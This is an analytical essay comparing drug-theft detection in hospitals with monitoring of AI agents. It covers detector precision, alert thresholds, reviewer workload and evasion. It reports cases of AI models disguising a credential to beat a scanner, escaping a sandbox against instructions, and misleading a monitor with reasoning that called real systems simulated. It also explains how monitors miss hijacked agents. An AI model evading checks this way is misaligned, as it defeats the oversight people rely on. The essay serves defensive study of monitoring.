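People disagree about the cause. The nursing board wrote that the software was in an "initial learning phase". A Wolters Kluwer executive, speaking generally, said the software has no such phase, because the company trains it on 9 to 12 months of a new hospital's past data. One consultant suspected user error. Jacob Smith, who runs drug security at Johns Hopkins Medicine, said that in his experience such software works less well in operating rooms, where staff dispense and chart drugs differently. His explanation fits the limits of the 2022 study, which had only nursing staff among its known thieves and left anaesthesia to later research.

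A single failure can't show how often the software fails. CBS News reports that hospitals don't have to report such failures, so nobody can work out the rate.

### Detectors of hijacked agents

AI researchers have many more labelled cases than hospitals, because they can stage attacks on their own agents. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) shows that their tests can still mislead. In the paper's attacks, an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email, and the agent then works for the attacker. The detectors are meant to identify the hijacked sessions afterwards from the agent's tool calls.

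Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven earlier evaluations, including Zavrak's and those of *TrajAD* and *Trajectory Guard*. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test data. None of the evaluations varied that share, and six did not test the detector on data from a second source.

The researchers then tested several detectors on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 artificial sessions. One of their measures was AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen attacked session higher than a randomly chosen innocent one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and one that scores sessions at random has 0.5. AUROC doesn't change when attacks become rare, because it always compares one attacked session with one innocent one.

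One detector used the number of calls to each tool and ten features of the agent's behaviour, such as session length. Its AUROC was 0.879. At the threshold the researchers chose, it caught 77% of attacks and flagged 19% of harmless sessions. Half of the test sessions were attacks, so about 80% of its alerts in the test would be correct.

If 2% of sessions are attacks, 1,000 sessions include 20 attacks, and the detector catches 15 of them. It also flags 188 of the other 980 sessions. Its precision is 0.076, or roughly 12 false alerts for every real one. Random flagging would have a precision of 0.02, so the detector is almost four times better than chance. If only one session in 1,000 were an attack, about one alert in 250 would be real.

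Precision also depended on which innocent sessions were in the test. The detector flagged 12% of ordinary sessions but 39% of "hard negatives", which are innocent sessions that resemble attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision was 0.117 when all the innocent sessions were ordinary and 0.039 when they were all hard negatives. Testing on easier innocent sessions can therefore triple a detector's apparent precision.

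The table compares the detectors on AgentDrift and on AgentDojo, a second benchmark that records real runs by five language models. The researchers trained the first four detectors only on AgentDrift. The last two are general-purpose language models that follow the published instructions of a monitor called AlignmentCheck, and the researchers did not train them on either benchmark.

| What the detector uses | AUROC on AgentDrift | Precision there at a 2% attack rate | AUROC on AgentDojo |
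|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.054 | 0.482 |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.076 | 0.473 |
| Behaviour and the sequence of tools | 0.936 | 0.238 | 0.513 |
| Full text of every step | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.520 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 0.073 | 0.930 |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 0.054 | 0.934 |
| Random scores | 0.500 | 0.020 | 0.500 |

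All four trained detectors did no better than chance on AgentDojo. The detector that used tool counts flagged 22.4% of the innocent sessions and 22.5% of the hijacked ones, so its alerts didn't help distinguish the two.

The detector that read the full text shows how this can happen. It scored almost perfectly on AgentDrift, but it had learned to recognise how the data were made. Its strongest sign of an innocent session was the number "2026", which appeared in 74% of ordinary training sessions and only 5% of attacked ones. AgentDojo has a similar flaw. Five fixed phrases from the planted instructions appear in 99.6% of its hijacked sessions and in none of the innocent ones, so searching for those phrases gives an AUROC of 0.998. A developer who tested on only one of these benchmarks could easily think the problem was solved.

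New tools also caused failures. Hiding all the tool names in the AgentDrift test sessions lowered the AUROC of the detector that read tool sequences from 0.936 to 0.674 and raised its false-positive rate from 4.5% to 74%. The AUROC of the simpler detector, which ignored tool names, stayed at 0.830. The more complex detectors lost their advantage once about half of the tool calls involved unfamiliar tools, which could happen fairly quickly at a company that keeps giving its agents new ones.

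The false alarms occurred because the sequence detector had a placeholder for unknown tools, but no training session contained an unknown tool, so the placeholder never got a useful value. Replacing a fifth of the tool names with the placeholder during training largely fixed the problem. The false-positive rate then stayed between 5% and 7%, although the AUROC still fell to 0.794 when every name was hidden.

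AlignmentCheck did much better on the second benchmark. It checks whether each action serves the user's request, which probably carries over to new tools more easily than counting familiar ones. But at a 2% attack rate, most of its alerts would still be false, with a precision on AgentDojo of 0.096 with Llama and 0.320 with Claude. Even these results may be optimistic, because Meta, which published AlignmentCheck's instructions, had also evaluated them on AgentDojo.

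The study is limited because AgentDrift is artificial, the AgentDojo data include only 392 innocent sessions, and the researchers tested transfer in only one direction. Other detectors might transfer better, but they would also be less precise when the behavior they look for is rare.

### A test procedure

The failures in these studies suggest a test that a hospital or an AI developer could run before relying on a detector.

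1. Use confirmed cases as labels. In a hospital that could mean a confession, or missing drugs that an investigator has traced to one person. For an agent it could mean a breach that appears in records the agent did not write. The evidence behind the label should be something the detector doesn't read, because otherwise the detector can score well by recalculating the label. Unresolved cases should be counted separately, not treated as innocent.

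2. Fix the detector and its threshold, then test them on later records. The test should go through those records in order and use only what was available on each date, so that a waste entry from Tuesday cannot influence Monday's alert. The lead time should start from when the misbehaviour began, if anyone knows that date, and alerts from before then should count as false.

3. Keep some wards or tools out of the training data. Random splits put records from the same nurse, project or tool on both sides, which can hide a failure. In Zavrak's study, according to Abbasi and colleagues, one kind of detector fell from an AUROC of 0.898 to 0.640 when the test used new tasks. Abbasi and colleagues found that new tasks cost their own detectors little and new tools cost them a lot, so it is worth testing each kind of novelty separately. A hospital should report operating rooms on their own.

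4. Calculate precision at realistic base rates. A tester can use plenty of real cases to measure sensitivity, as long as the false-positive rate comes from ordinary records and the calculation then uses a plausible base rate. Since nobody knows the true rate, the tester should try several. The number of innocent records matters too. The text-reading detector raised no false alarms on 825 innocent sessions, but that result is compatible with a false-positive rate of about 0.4%. If one session in 1,000 were an attack, as few as one in seven of its alerts might be real.

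5. Plant cases that the detector's builders haven't seen. Anthropic does this with transcripts. A hospital should plant them in a copy of its records, because a false entry in a live chart could harm a patient or get a nurse accused. If a detector catches all of 59 independent planted cases, its sensitivity to cases of that kind is at least 95%, with 95% confidence. The result doesn't extend to methods that nobody thought to plant.

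6. Compare the detector with random flagging and with a simple count, giving each the same number of alerts. The random version should run many times on the same records, to show how often luck alone would match the detector's catches and lead times.

The last comparison should match how people will use the alerts. Suppose the three health systems with known thieves could investigate 200 of their 11,541 nurses. Choosing the 200 at random would find 0.4 of the 22 known thieves on average, and the chance of finding at least three would be under 1%. If the detector's 200 highest-ranked nurses included three thieves, the detector would almost certainly be better than chance, but it would have missed 19 thieves and sent investigators after 197 other people, nearly all of them probably honest. If a list of the 200 nurses with the most withdrawals per shift contained five of the thieves, the health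 systems would do better to start with that list.

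## Setting the alert threshold to fit the reviewers' time

Somebody has to investigate every alert, and when misbehaviour is rare, most of that work concerns innocent people. If a monitor raises more alerts than the reviewers can handle, some real cases will sit unread in the queue. A hospital or an AI developer therefore has to know how many hours its reviewers have before it decides how suspicious a record must look to trigger an alert.

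### What 493 alerts would cost

If the base rate of theft is *b*, a monitor with sensitivity *s* and false-positive rate *f* that checks *N* nurses flags *sbN* thieves and *f*(1 − *b*)*N* honest nurses. Dividing the number of flagged thieves by the total number of nurses flagged gives the precision formula introduced earlier.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors for AI models, uses that formula to report precision at a chosen base rate. It is often easier to work with the ratio of real alerts to false ones:

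real alerts : false alerts = *b*/(1 − *b*) × *s*/*f*.

The first factor depends only on how common theft is. The second, *s*/*f*, is how many times more likely the monitor is to flag a thief than an honest nurse.

Suppose a monitor flags nurses with a sensitivity of 96.6% and a false-positive rate of 4.1%, and is applied to the 11,541 nurses in the study by Knight and colleagues, 22 of whom were known thieves. The study published those rates, but they measured agreement with a label on single transactions, so this example doesn't estimate how well the software finds thieves. The monitor would flag 21 thieves and 472 honest nurses, a precision of about 4%. It is about 24 times as likely to flag a thief as an honest nurse, but there are 524 honest nurses for every thief, so it would produce roughly 22 false alerts for each real one.

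The ten hospitals' audit times turn these alerts into hours.

| | By hand | With joined records |
|---|---|---|
| One audit | 4–20 hours | 10–30 minutes |
| All 493 alerts | 1,972–9,860 hours | 82–247 hours |
| Each thief found | 94–470 hours | 4–12 hours |

Doing the audits by hand would take between one and five and a half full-time investigators working for a year. If the records were joined, one person could finish them in two to six weeks.

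An audit only compares records, so some honest nurses will still look suspicious after one. In a survey by the software vendor Wolters Kluwer, 71% of respondents spent eight hours or more on each investigation, and nearly a third of institutions investigated 11 or more cases a year. Capacity is growing, as Shaw reports in *Anesthesiology News* that hospitals conducted 61% more diversion investigations in 2024 than in 2023 and closed each about 40 days sooner. Even so, 493 alerts would overwhelm most programmes.

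Computer security teams have worked with much lower precision. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a research survey, cites one large operation where about one in 10,000 daily alerts was linked to a true attack.

### Working back from the hours available

Suppose one investigator has 1,600 hours a year and needs eight hours per audit, which allows 200 audits. If about 20 of those are of thieves, the monitor can flag at most 180 of the 11,519 honest nurses, a false-positive rate of 1.6%. At 30 minutes per audit, the same person could do 3,200, and the hospital could accept a false-positive rate of about 28%. Faster audits can therefore help a hospital catch more thieves by letting it lower the alert threshold.

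Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) compare AI monitors in a similar way in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. Each monitor scores an agent's messages from 1 to 10 for suspicion, and a session goes to audit when a score reaches the threshold. The researchers cap the false-positive rate at 10% and look for the monitor with the highest sensitivity under that cap. They avoid the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, because it changes with the share of harmful sessions in the test.

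A 10% cap on the false-positive rate is still very loose for a busy developer. With 100,000 trajectories a month, it would allow almost 10,000 false alerts. Reviewers who can read 50 alerts a week would need a rate of about 0.2%, and the monitor that performs best at 10% may not perform best at that lower rate.

The simplest way to reduce alerts is to raise the threshold. The table extends the hospital example by assuming that the suspicion scores of thieves and honest nurses form two bell curves of equal width.

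| False-positive rate | Thieves flagged, of 22 | Honest nurses flagged | Precision | Audit hours by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1% | 21 | 472 | 4% | 1,972–9,860 |
| 1% | 20 | 115 | 15% | 540–2,700 |
| 0.2% | 17 | 23 | 42% | 160–800 |

Lowering the false-positive rate from 4.1% to 1% removes 357 false alerts and misses one more thief, while lowering it further to 0.2% removes only another 92 and misses three more. Real scores could be much less favourable than these curves, since a thief who takes very little may be indistinguishable from an honest colleague at any threshold.

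A threshold may also perform differently on new data. Abbasi and colleagues set one for their tool-sequence detector to catch 80% of hijacked sessions, but it caught 68% in the test. The number of alerts can also change, so a developer should recheck it and the detection rate whenever the work or the tools change.

### Pooling alerts by person or session

Reviewers can also save time by treating all the alerts about one nurse as a single case. Suppose an honest nurse makes 500 transactions a month and the monitor wrongly flags 2% of them. The nurse would then get ten alerts a month on average, with a standard deviation of about three. If the hospital opens a case only when a nurse has 20 or more alerts in a month, it will investigate about three honest nurses in 1,000 each month. A thief whose thefts add 15 alerts to the usual ten would reach 20 in about 97% of months.

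This calculation assumes that false alerts fall on honest nurses at random, but a nurse who charts carelessly will collect many of them. Similar clustering appears in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), which tests a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on agents under pressure to leak information. At a nominal rate of 5% of calls, about 69% of episodes would have had at least one flag if flags were independent. The actual share was 59%, because some episodes had several flags. Clustering reduces the number of cases to open but makes a high alert count weaker evidence of misconduct.

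The 5% and the 59% describe the same probe at the same threshold. If each flag sends one call to a reviewer, the 5% determines the workload. If a flag stops the agent, more than half of the episodes end early. So a developer who wants to stop agents automatically has to set the threshold based on the share of episodes flagged.

Pooling takes time, which matters when harm is hard to reverse. Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful request into steps that each look harmless. They gave a monitor credit only if its first flag came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the user's goal, a window with a median length of ten messages. Some monitors distinguished harmful sessions from harmless ones very well, but all did poorly at placing the first flag inside the window. A reviewer can still learn from a late flag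 but can't use it to recall data the agent has already sent.

A monitor can also miss a single bad act in a long record. In tests described in Anthropic's April 2026 risk report, the company's monitor flagged 87% of a set of difficult transcripts. That share fell to 63% when Anthropic put 200,000 tokens of harmless text before each transcript (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one), and to 32% when it also added 200,000 tokens afterwards. The last test is less like real use, because Anthropic runs the monitor many times during a session. On another set of transcripts, the monitor still flagged 87% after 400,000 tokens of harmless text, so the size of the problem depends on the case.

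Reviewers can avoid some of this loss by setting two thresholds, one for a person's or session's total and a much higher one for any single act. A nurse's twentieth late waste entry would then open a case, as would a single entry serious enough to need immediate attention.

### A second stage that filters the first

A fast first monitor can read everything and pass its alerts to a slower, more careful one. In the hospital example, if the second stage keeps the alerts for 90% of the flagged thieves and 10% of the flagged honest nurses, the 493 alerts fall to 66, 19 of them for actual thieves. Precision rises from 4% to 29%, but two more thieves go undetected. The second stage should use different evidence where possible, because if both stages rely on the same chart, one misleading entry can cause both to make the same mistake.

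Anthropic monitors its staff's use of Claude with this design. The first stage reads a sample of the traffic. In April the fuller of its two monitors flagged about 1% of what it read, after Anthropic switched to a version that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

| Test | Share flagged by the earlier version | Share flagged by the version that reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary internal traffic | 0.3% | 1% |
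| Attack transcripts that people wrote for an exercise | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sessions in which Claude completed a hidden harmful task (69) | 70% | 93% |
| Real transcripts of reckless or insecure behaviour | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |

The newer version caught about a third more of the hidden harmful tasks but more than tripled the alerts on ordinary traffic. The ratio *s*/*f* for the hidden tasks fell from about 233 to 93, so the newer version is less precise. This is reasonable for a first stage, as long as the second stage can remove the extra false alerts.

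The second stage discarded 95% of the fuller monitor's alerts. Software then summarised the rest and selected the most worrying, and researchers read about 50 trajectories a week from both monitors combined. The 95% filter probably accounts for only part of the reduction. If it alone had cut the alerts to 50 a week, the first stage would have raised 1,000 a week from only 100,000 exchanges, which seems far too few for a company whose staff use agents all day. The software's selection therefore probably determined much of what researchers saw, and Anthropic published no separate test of that step.

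To test the second stage, Anthropic planted the five attack transcripts from the exercise in a day's traffic, and four of them reached the researchers. That is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 28% to over 99%. If 80 of 100 planted transcripts had reached them, the interval would be 71% to 87%. Even a pipeline that kept only half of all real cases would pass at least four of five transcripts about 19% of the time. Anthropic also changed the filters regularly without measuring how each change affected sensitivity, so the result may soon have been out of date.

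The first stage flagged the two mass deletions of computing jobs, but the second stage dropped them, which is a different kind of failure. If it dropped them because it favours more dangerous behaviour, it would also drop the next accidental deletion. A retention rate of 80% is an average across types of case, so the rate for one type could be close to zero.

By August the filter was much stricter. According to thezvi, that month's risk report shows the second stage cutting false positives by a factor of about 185, compared with the factor of 20 implied by April's 95% reduction. It also lost most of the true positives in two of the tests. People still read about 50 trajectories a week.

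The effect on precision depends on the base rate. The table uses an assumed rate of 0.01%, Anthropic's upper limit for getting around restrictions, so 1,000 of its ten million exchanges are real cases. The first stage catches 93% of them. The April filter keeps 80% of real cases, and the August filter keeps 45%, a figure invented to represent losing most of them.

| | Real cases left | False alerts left | Precision |
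|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 930 | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| With the April filter | 744 | 5,000 | 13% |
| With the August filter | 419 | 540 | 44% |

The stricter filter might be the better choice. If reviewers can read only 500 of these alerts, chosen at random, they would find about 65 real cases after the April filter and about 218 after the August one. But thezvi points out that losing real cases to a filter is tolerable only if the losses are close to random. If the filter always drops the same type of case, reviewers will never learn that such cases exist.

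### How the losses multiply

A real case has to get through every stage before anyone can act on it. If the stages miss cases independently,

overall sensitivity = coverage × first stage × second stage × human reviewer.

*SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that investigate security alerts, gives a rough figure for the last term. It puts experienced human analysts at 85% to 90% of true alerts recognised. Suppose a developer monitors 90% of its traffic, and take 93% for the first stage, 80% for the second and 87% for the reviewer. Then

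0.90 × 0.93 × 0.80 × 0.87 ≈ 58%.

The system misses about four cases in ten, even though every stage has a rate of at least 80%. If the second stage's true rate were 28%, the bottom of the interval from the planted transcripts, the system would catch only 20% of cases. With the second stage back at 80% but coverage at 50%, it would catch 32%. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's fuller monitor read roughly half of the text from agent software at some point, though the company's other monitor would catch some of the cases it missed.

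A developer has a better chance of catching a model that acts more than once. If a system catches each act with a probability of 58%, it catches at least one of three independent acts 93% of the time. Anthropic relies partly on this, arguing that a model that tried to cause serious harm once would probably try again. In its simplest version of the argument, a model attacks with probability *p* at each of *n* opportunities. The chance of exactly one attack is greatest when *p* = 1/*n*, where it is about 37% (1/*e*) for large *n*. So with many opportunities, there is at least about a 63% chance that the model attacks either never or more than once, whatever *p* is. With only three opportunities, the minimum is about 56%.

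This is weaker support than it seems, because the 63% includes a 37% chance of no attack. At that value of *p*, if any attack happens, the chance that it is the only one is 37/63, or about 58%. Given at least one attack, a second is more likely than not only if the model averages more than about 1.26 attacks. Anthropic also argues that a model is unlikely to choose *p* so exactly, but if *p* is smaller, any attack that occurs is even more likely to be the only one. Repeated attempts also do little to help detection when they all fall into the same blind spot.

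### Ranking alerts by possible harm

Reviewers with more alerts than they can read can rank them by how much damage the possible breach would do, weighted by how likely it is. An alert with a 30% chance of being a minor breach might rank below one with a 3% chance of being a breach 50 times as bad, since 0.30 × 1 is 0.3 and 0.03 × 50 is 1.5. A hospital could put signs of tampering with injectable drugs ahead of missing tablets, because tampering can infect patients.

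By the same reasoning, if missing a real case is *R* times as bad as checking a false alarm, an alert is worth reviewing when the probability that it is real is above 1/(*R* + 1). *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), which studies when software should refer an agent's actions to a person, treats missing the most dangerous actions as 50 times as bad as a false alarm. The cut-off is then about 2%, so even the 493 hospital alerts, with their average precision of 4%, would be worth checking. In the paper, referring everything did the least total harm at this ratio. The ratio is the paper's own choice, and the paper notes that a less extreme one would change the result.

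People disagree about how to score harm, and reviewers may never see an alert with a low score. They could miss a case like Anthropic's job deletions this way, because losing many computing jobs is a serious nuisance but far from a catastrophe. A reviewer who can check 50 alerts a week could take 45 from the top of the ranking and pick the other five at random from the rest. That would add up to 260 random picks a year, enough to reveal a common type of case that the ranking undervalues.

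### When reviewers get tired or expect false alarms

The cut-off calculation assumes that reviewers are equally careful however many actions they review. *Oversight Has a Capacity* also simulates a reviewer who is perfectly reliable when fresh but less reliable as the load increases. Referring more actions to this reviewer made the system safer up to a point, after which the tired reviewer missed too much. The fatigue curve is an assumption, and all the results come from the same 125 actions, so we can't tell from the simulation where that point lies for a real team.

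Lowering the alert threshold can cause reviewers to catch fewer real cases. Suppose ten real cases occur in a week. At a high threshold, the monitor raises 50 alerts, which include eight of the cases, and reviewers recognise 90% of those eight, or about seven. At a low threshold, it raises 500 alerts, which include all ten cases, but hurried reviewers recognise only five of them.

Human reviewers also wrongly suspect innocent people. The analysts in *SIR-Bench* reject only 70% to 80% of false alarms. If a hospital's auditors did equally well on the 493 alerts, they would confirm alerts about 18 or 19 thieves and roughly 94 to 142 honest nurses. These rates come from security work under time pressure, and drug auditors may do better, but an alert they confirm could still easily be about an honest person.

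Reading a complete agent transcript seems even harder. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), people examined 55 sabotaged and 49 honest research assignments and estimated how likely each was to involve sabotage. The last column shows what precision would be if 1% of assignments were sabotaged.

| Flag if the stated probability is at least | Sabotaged, flagged | Honest, flagged | Precision at a 1% base rate |
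|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45 of 55 | 36 of 49 | 1.1% |
| 50% | 30 of 55 | 17 of 49 | 1.6% |
| 54% | 28 of 55 | 15 of 49 | 1.7% |
| 70% | 12 of 55 | 10 of 49 | 1.1% |

Raising the threshold hardly improved precision, because it removed flags on sabotaged and honest assignments at similar rates. At the 50% threshold, 10,000 assignments would produce about 55 correct flags and 3,435 false ones. At 90%, the auditors flagged two sabotaged assignments and no honest ones, but with only 49 honest assignments in the sample, the false-positive rate could still be about 6%. Auditors might also flag more cautiously if they knew that sabotage was rare. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that a human reviewer will correct the monitor's errors.

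Reviewers at Anthropic sometimes made the opposite error and dismissed correct flags as false positives. The company trains models in environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. Its monitors flag environments that reward cheating or don't work properly, and a person then decides whether each flag is right. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that the mistaken dismissals had left flawed environments in training for too long. By that spring, staff were producing environments faster than the company could vet them, and problems were arising faster than it could filter or fix them.

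Anthropic doesn't say how many flags were wrongly dismissed or why. The backlog may have contributed, since dismissing a flag is quicker than repairing an environment. A very low base rate doesn't explain the dismissals well. When the company froze changes to its environments for about a month in April, it flagged more than 10% of those in use and reinstated them only after repairs. At a base rate of 10%, half the flags would be correct even from a monitor with 90% sensitivity and a 10% false-positive rate.

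The company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and working with the people who build the environments to make the flags more precise. It could also have a second person review a random sample of dismissed flags, without seeing the first decision, to estimate how many were wrongly dismissed. Sampling separately from the start and end of shifts would show whether tired reviewers make more of these mistakes. If they do, the manager could give each reviewer fewer alerts.

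## When the person or agent being watched adapts

A monitor's sensitivity, measured on past cases, applies only to people who steal the way past thieves did. A nurse who knows that the hospital compares withdrawals with the chart can switch to another method. Sensitivity then falls unnoticed, because missed thefts trigger no alerts. AI agents can also adapt, either during training or by trying another route after being blocked within a session.

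### How insiders keep the records looking normal

An insider can exploit weaknesses in peer comparison, reconciliation and witnessed disposal. A thief who keeps withdrawals within the normal range won't stand out from colleagues, and one who completes the paperwork can make the amounts balance. A witness may sign for a disposal out of trust, or because they are helping the thief.

Staying within the normal range at least limits how much a thief can take. Suppose nurses on a ward withdraw an average of 53 doses a month, and the software flags anyone who withdraws more than 82. A typical nurse could then steal up to 29 doses a month without being flagged. That is enough to harm many patients, though someone with a growing addiction may soon want more than that.

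False paperwork hides theft because reconciliation can't distinguish a false entry from a true one. *Unveiling hidden connections* describes an emergency nurse who made withdrawals look authorised by entering orders that doctors had never given. The nurse worked in a busy department, had won colleagues' trust, and stole from several institutions before anyone found out. In another case, a nurse's stock records showed discrepancies, but colleagues covered for the nurse and the thefts continued.

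A thief may not need an accomplice to get a witness's signature. Cu and colleagues call drug disposal an "honor system", and in more than a third of the disposals they observed, the witness saw neither the label nor the volume. An honest but trusting witness can also mislead an investigator by confirming a disposal they never checked.

### What a study of two emergency departments measured

*Unveiling hidden connections* examined how working relationships might create such openings at two large Toronto hospitals. The researchers used notes from 63 hours of observation in 2018 and 2019 to identify 15 tasks where theft could occur, such as creating an order or finding a witness. In 2022 and 2023, they asked emergency staff which of these tasks they did and how often. The resulting network linked 116 people to the 15 tasks.

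Nurses were at the centre of the network. At one hospital, 43 of the 59 people in the network were nurses who said they did every task, and at the other, 24 of 57 were. Doctors mostly created orders, though only three doctors at the first hospital answered the survey. The task involving the most people was handling orders for patients the hospital had not admitted. Doctors create these orders, nurses follow them and pharmacists review them. The researchers worry that each may act on another's decision without checking it closely.

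A nurse who does every task could falsify the entries at several steps so that they agree. But when many nurses do the same tasks, more people could notice something wrong. The researchers make both arguments, and they can't tell from their data which effect is larger because they didn't measure any thefts.

The network also linked people to tasks, not to each other, so it can't show who trusts whom or whether close colleagues check each other less carefully. The researchers acknowledge this and recommend studying suspected or confirmed cases next. Their survey of attitudes is perhaps more informative. About 70% of staff were confident in their unit's safeguards, and 68% said they would report a colleague for suspicious activity. Fewer may actually do so, since people like to give the responsible answer.

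Dispensing cabinets already collect some of the missing information, because the record of a witnessed drug disposal names both the person disposing of the drug and the witness. ASHP recommends tracking patterns in who witnesses for whom. Suppose a nurse records 40 disposals in a month, and any of nine colleagues could have witnessed them. If the nurse asked whoever was free, each colleague would witness four or five on average, so one who witnessed 20 would stand out. The two might just work the same shifts, so a fair comparison would include only the colleagues on duty at each disposal.

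### Evidence that the insider does not write

Hospitals can make evasion harder by collecting evidence that the person under suspicion does not write.

| Countermeasure | Evidence it adds | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Blind count | The next person's count of the drawer | Whether a patient received a dose |
| Laboratory test of returned waste | The drug and its concentration | Theft of a dose that never comes back as waste |
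| Camera at the cabinet | Whether the witness looked at the syringe | What a clear liquid contains |
| Unannounced audit by outsiders | The state of stock and records on an ordinary day | Theft that leaves both looking correct |

ASHP recommends a blind count, made without seeing the expected number, every time someone opens a controlled-drug drawer. A thief can enter a false count, but the next person to open the drawer also has to count. If that count doesn't match the expected number, the loss probably happened between the two counts.

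Counting can't reveal that someone has replaced a drug with salt water. To detect this, ASHP recommends random laboratory tests of waste from high-risk areas such as operating rooms. The tests only work if staff hand in the leftover drug, but the teams that Cu and colleagues observed discarded it at the cabinet. The hospital also needs a record of everyone who handles a sample, or a thief could tamper with the sample too.

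Cameras are the least tested of these measures. Of the 28 people who answered the survey by Cu and colleagues, 19 said they would be at least somewhat comfortable with cameras at disposals. That suggests staff might accept cameras, but the researchers didn't test whether cameras catch anyone. Some of the researchers also have a financial interest in such technology.

A hospital can tell staff that it does unannounced audits and keep only the timing secret. ASHP advises telling staff to expect random compliance checks, which may deter some thefts. It also recommends that people from outside a unit do some of the audits, and that they take part in investigations to prevent bias. A manager who has worked with a nurse for ten years may be too ready to accept an innocent explanation.

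When the alert threshold is secret, the insider still writes the records but doesn't know which entries would look suspicious. Suppose the ward with the limit of 82 doses instead picks a new limit at random each month, anywhere from 65 to 95, and tells nobody. A nurse who withdraws 81 doses a month to stay under the old limit now has a 53% chance of being flagged each month, and a 90% chance of being flagged at least once within three months. The drawback is that an honest nurse who withdraws 70 doses a month would be flagged in about one month in six.

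There is little evidence that any of these measures reduces theft. Dispensing cabinets make routine blind counts practical, but Cu and colleagues describe the evidence for the cabinets as limited. The case for laboratory tests, unannounced audits and secret thresholds rests mostly on reasoning about how they work. That reasoning seems sound, but a hospital can't use it to estimate how many thefts each measure would catch or to decide which to pay for first.

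### A model that worked around a check on single actions

AI developers have seen an agent adapt to a check during a task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company built to work alone for very long periods. The model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, but during limited use inside the company it behaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed.

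In one session, the model found that other systems had submitted successful solutions to its problem, and it tried to retrieve them even though they were private. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected a login credential in the model's command. The model then disguised the credential from the scanner. It wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get around the scanner. Anyone reading the session could have seen this, but the scanner only checked individual actions for credentials.

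In another session, OpenAI told the model to post its results from a public benchmark only in the company's internal chat. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions, which asked for a public submission. It spent an hour finding a flaw in the sandbox, the isolated environment meant to block outside access, and then published the results. Earlier models had given up at this point, so the sandbox had seemed more secure than it was. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

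OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it develops. The monitor looks for signs that the model is getting around a user's restriction or a safety boundary, and it can pause the session and alert the user. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long sessions, and it trained this model to remember them better. Some of what looks like evasion may be forgetting, but forgetting can't explain the disguised credential.

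To test the new safeguards, OpenAI reran a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. Without the number of cases, it is hard to judge the size of the improvement. The model also didn't always misbehave in the same way when it repeated a task. OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to failures like these, so the test provides little evidence of how they would handle a new kind of workaround.

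The severity ratings may also be too lenient. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out before it ran. A hospital wouldn't treat an attempted drug theft as minor just because it failed.

After an alert, the user decides whether the session continues. This is a reasonable way to handle false alarms, but the user wants the task finished and may trust the agent, much like a busy colleague whom a nurse asks to witness a drug disposal. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the first several weeks after it began restoring access.

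### When an agent's reasoning misleads the monitor

A monitor that reads a whole session usually also reads the agent's explanation of its actions, and that explanation may be wrong. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic checked whether its stored-log monitor would have caught three incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during security tests.

In one case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. The monitor accepted this claim and flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, it flagged about 50%. In April, Anthropic's monitor had flagged about 1% of ordinary internal traffic, so this attack would hardly have stood out from ordinary traffic.

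In another incident, the monitor would have caught an internal research model when it could read the model's reasoning, but probably only because the model eventually noticed the harm it was causing and wrote about it. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged nothing. Anthropic suggests that the actions and results alone may not have made the harm clear.

A developer could run the monitor with and without the agent's reasoning and investigate if either version raises an alert. That would have caught both models, but it would cost about twice as much and produce more false alarms. If each version flagged 1% of ordinary traffic, together they would flag between 1% and 2%, depending on how much their errors overlapped. The version without reasoning might well flag more than 1%, since it isn't given an agent's legitimate explanation for an odd step.

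Anthropic also showed individual tool results from the incident to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to recognise that a system was real than Mythos 5 had been during the incident. So it may help to have a monitor judge the evidence before it reads the agent's interpretation, just as a witness should read a syringe's label before hearing what is supposed to be in it.

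Mythos 5 may not have been trying to deceive anyone. Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight in these incidents and describes the model's reasoning as biased towards continuing the task. Its analysis of the model's internal activity found only weak evidence that the model's writing sometimes differed from its internal state. The result for the monitor is the same whether an agent is lying or has convinced itself.

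Anthropic also tested how the models react to a block, using the classifier that screens actions in Claude Code before they run. The classifier would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions. When Anthropic reran the session from a denied action, Mythos 5 often tried something similar, and the classifier usually stopped it again. Claude Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real target after a block. Anthropic did only a few of these reruns and saw only simple workarounds. Still, a second attempt after a block is probably a much better warning sign than a single blocked action, which may be a mistake.

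### Why training against a monitor can teach concealment

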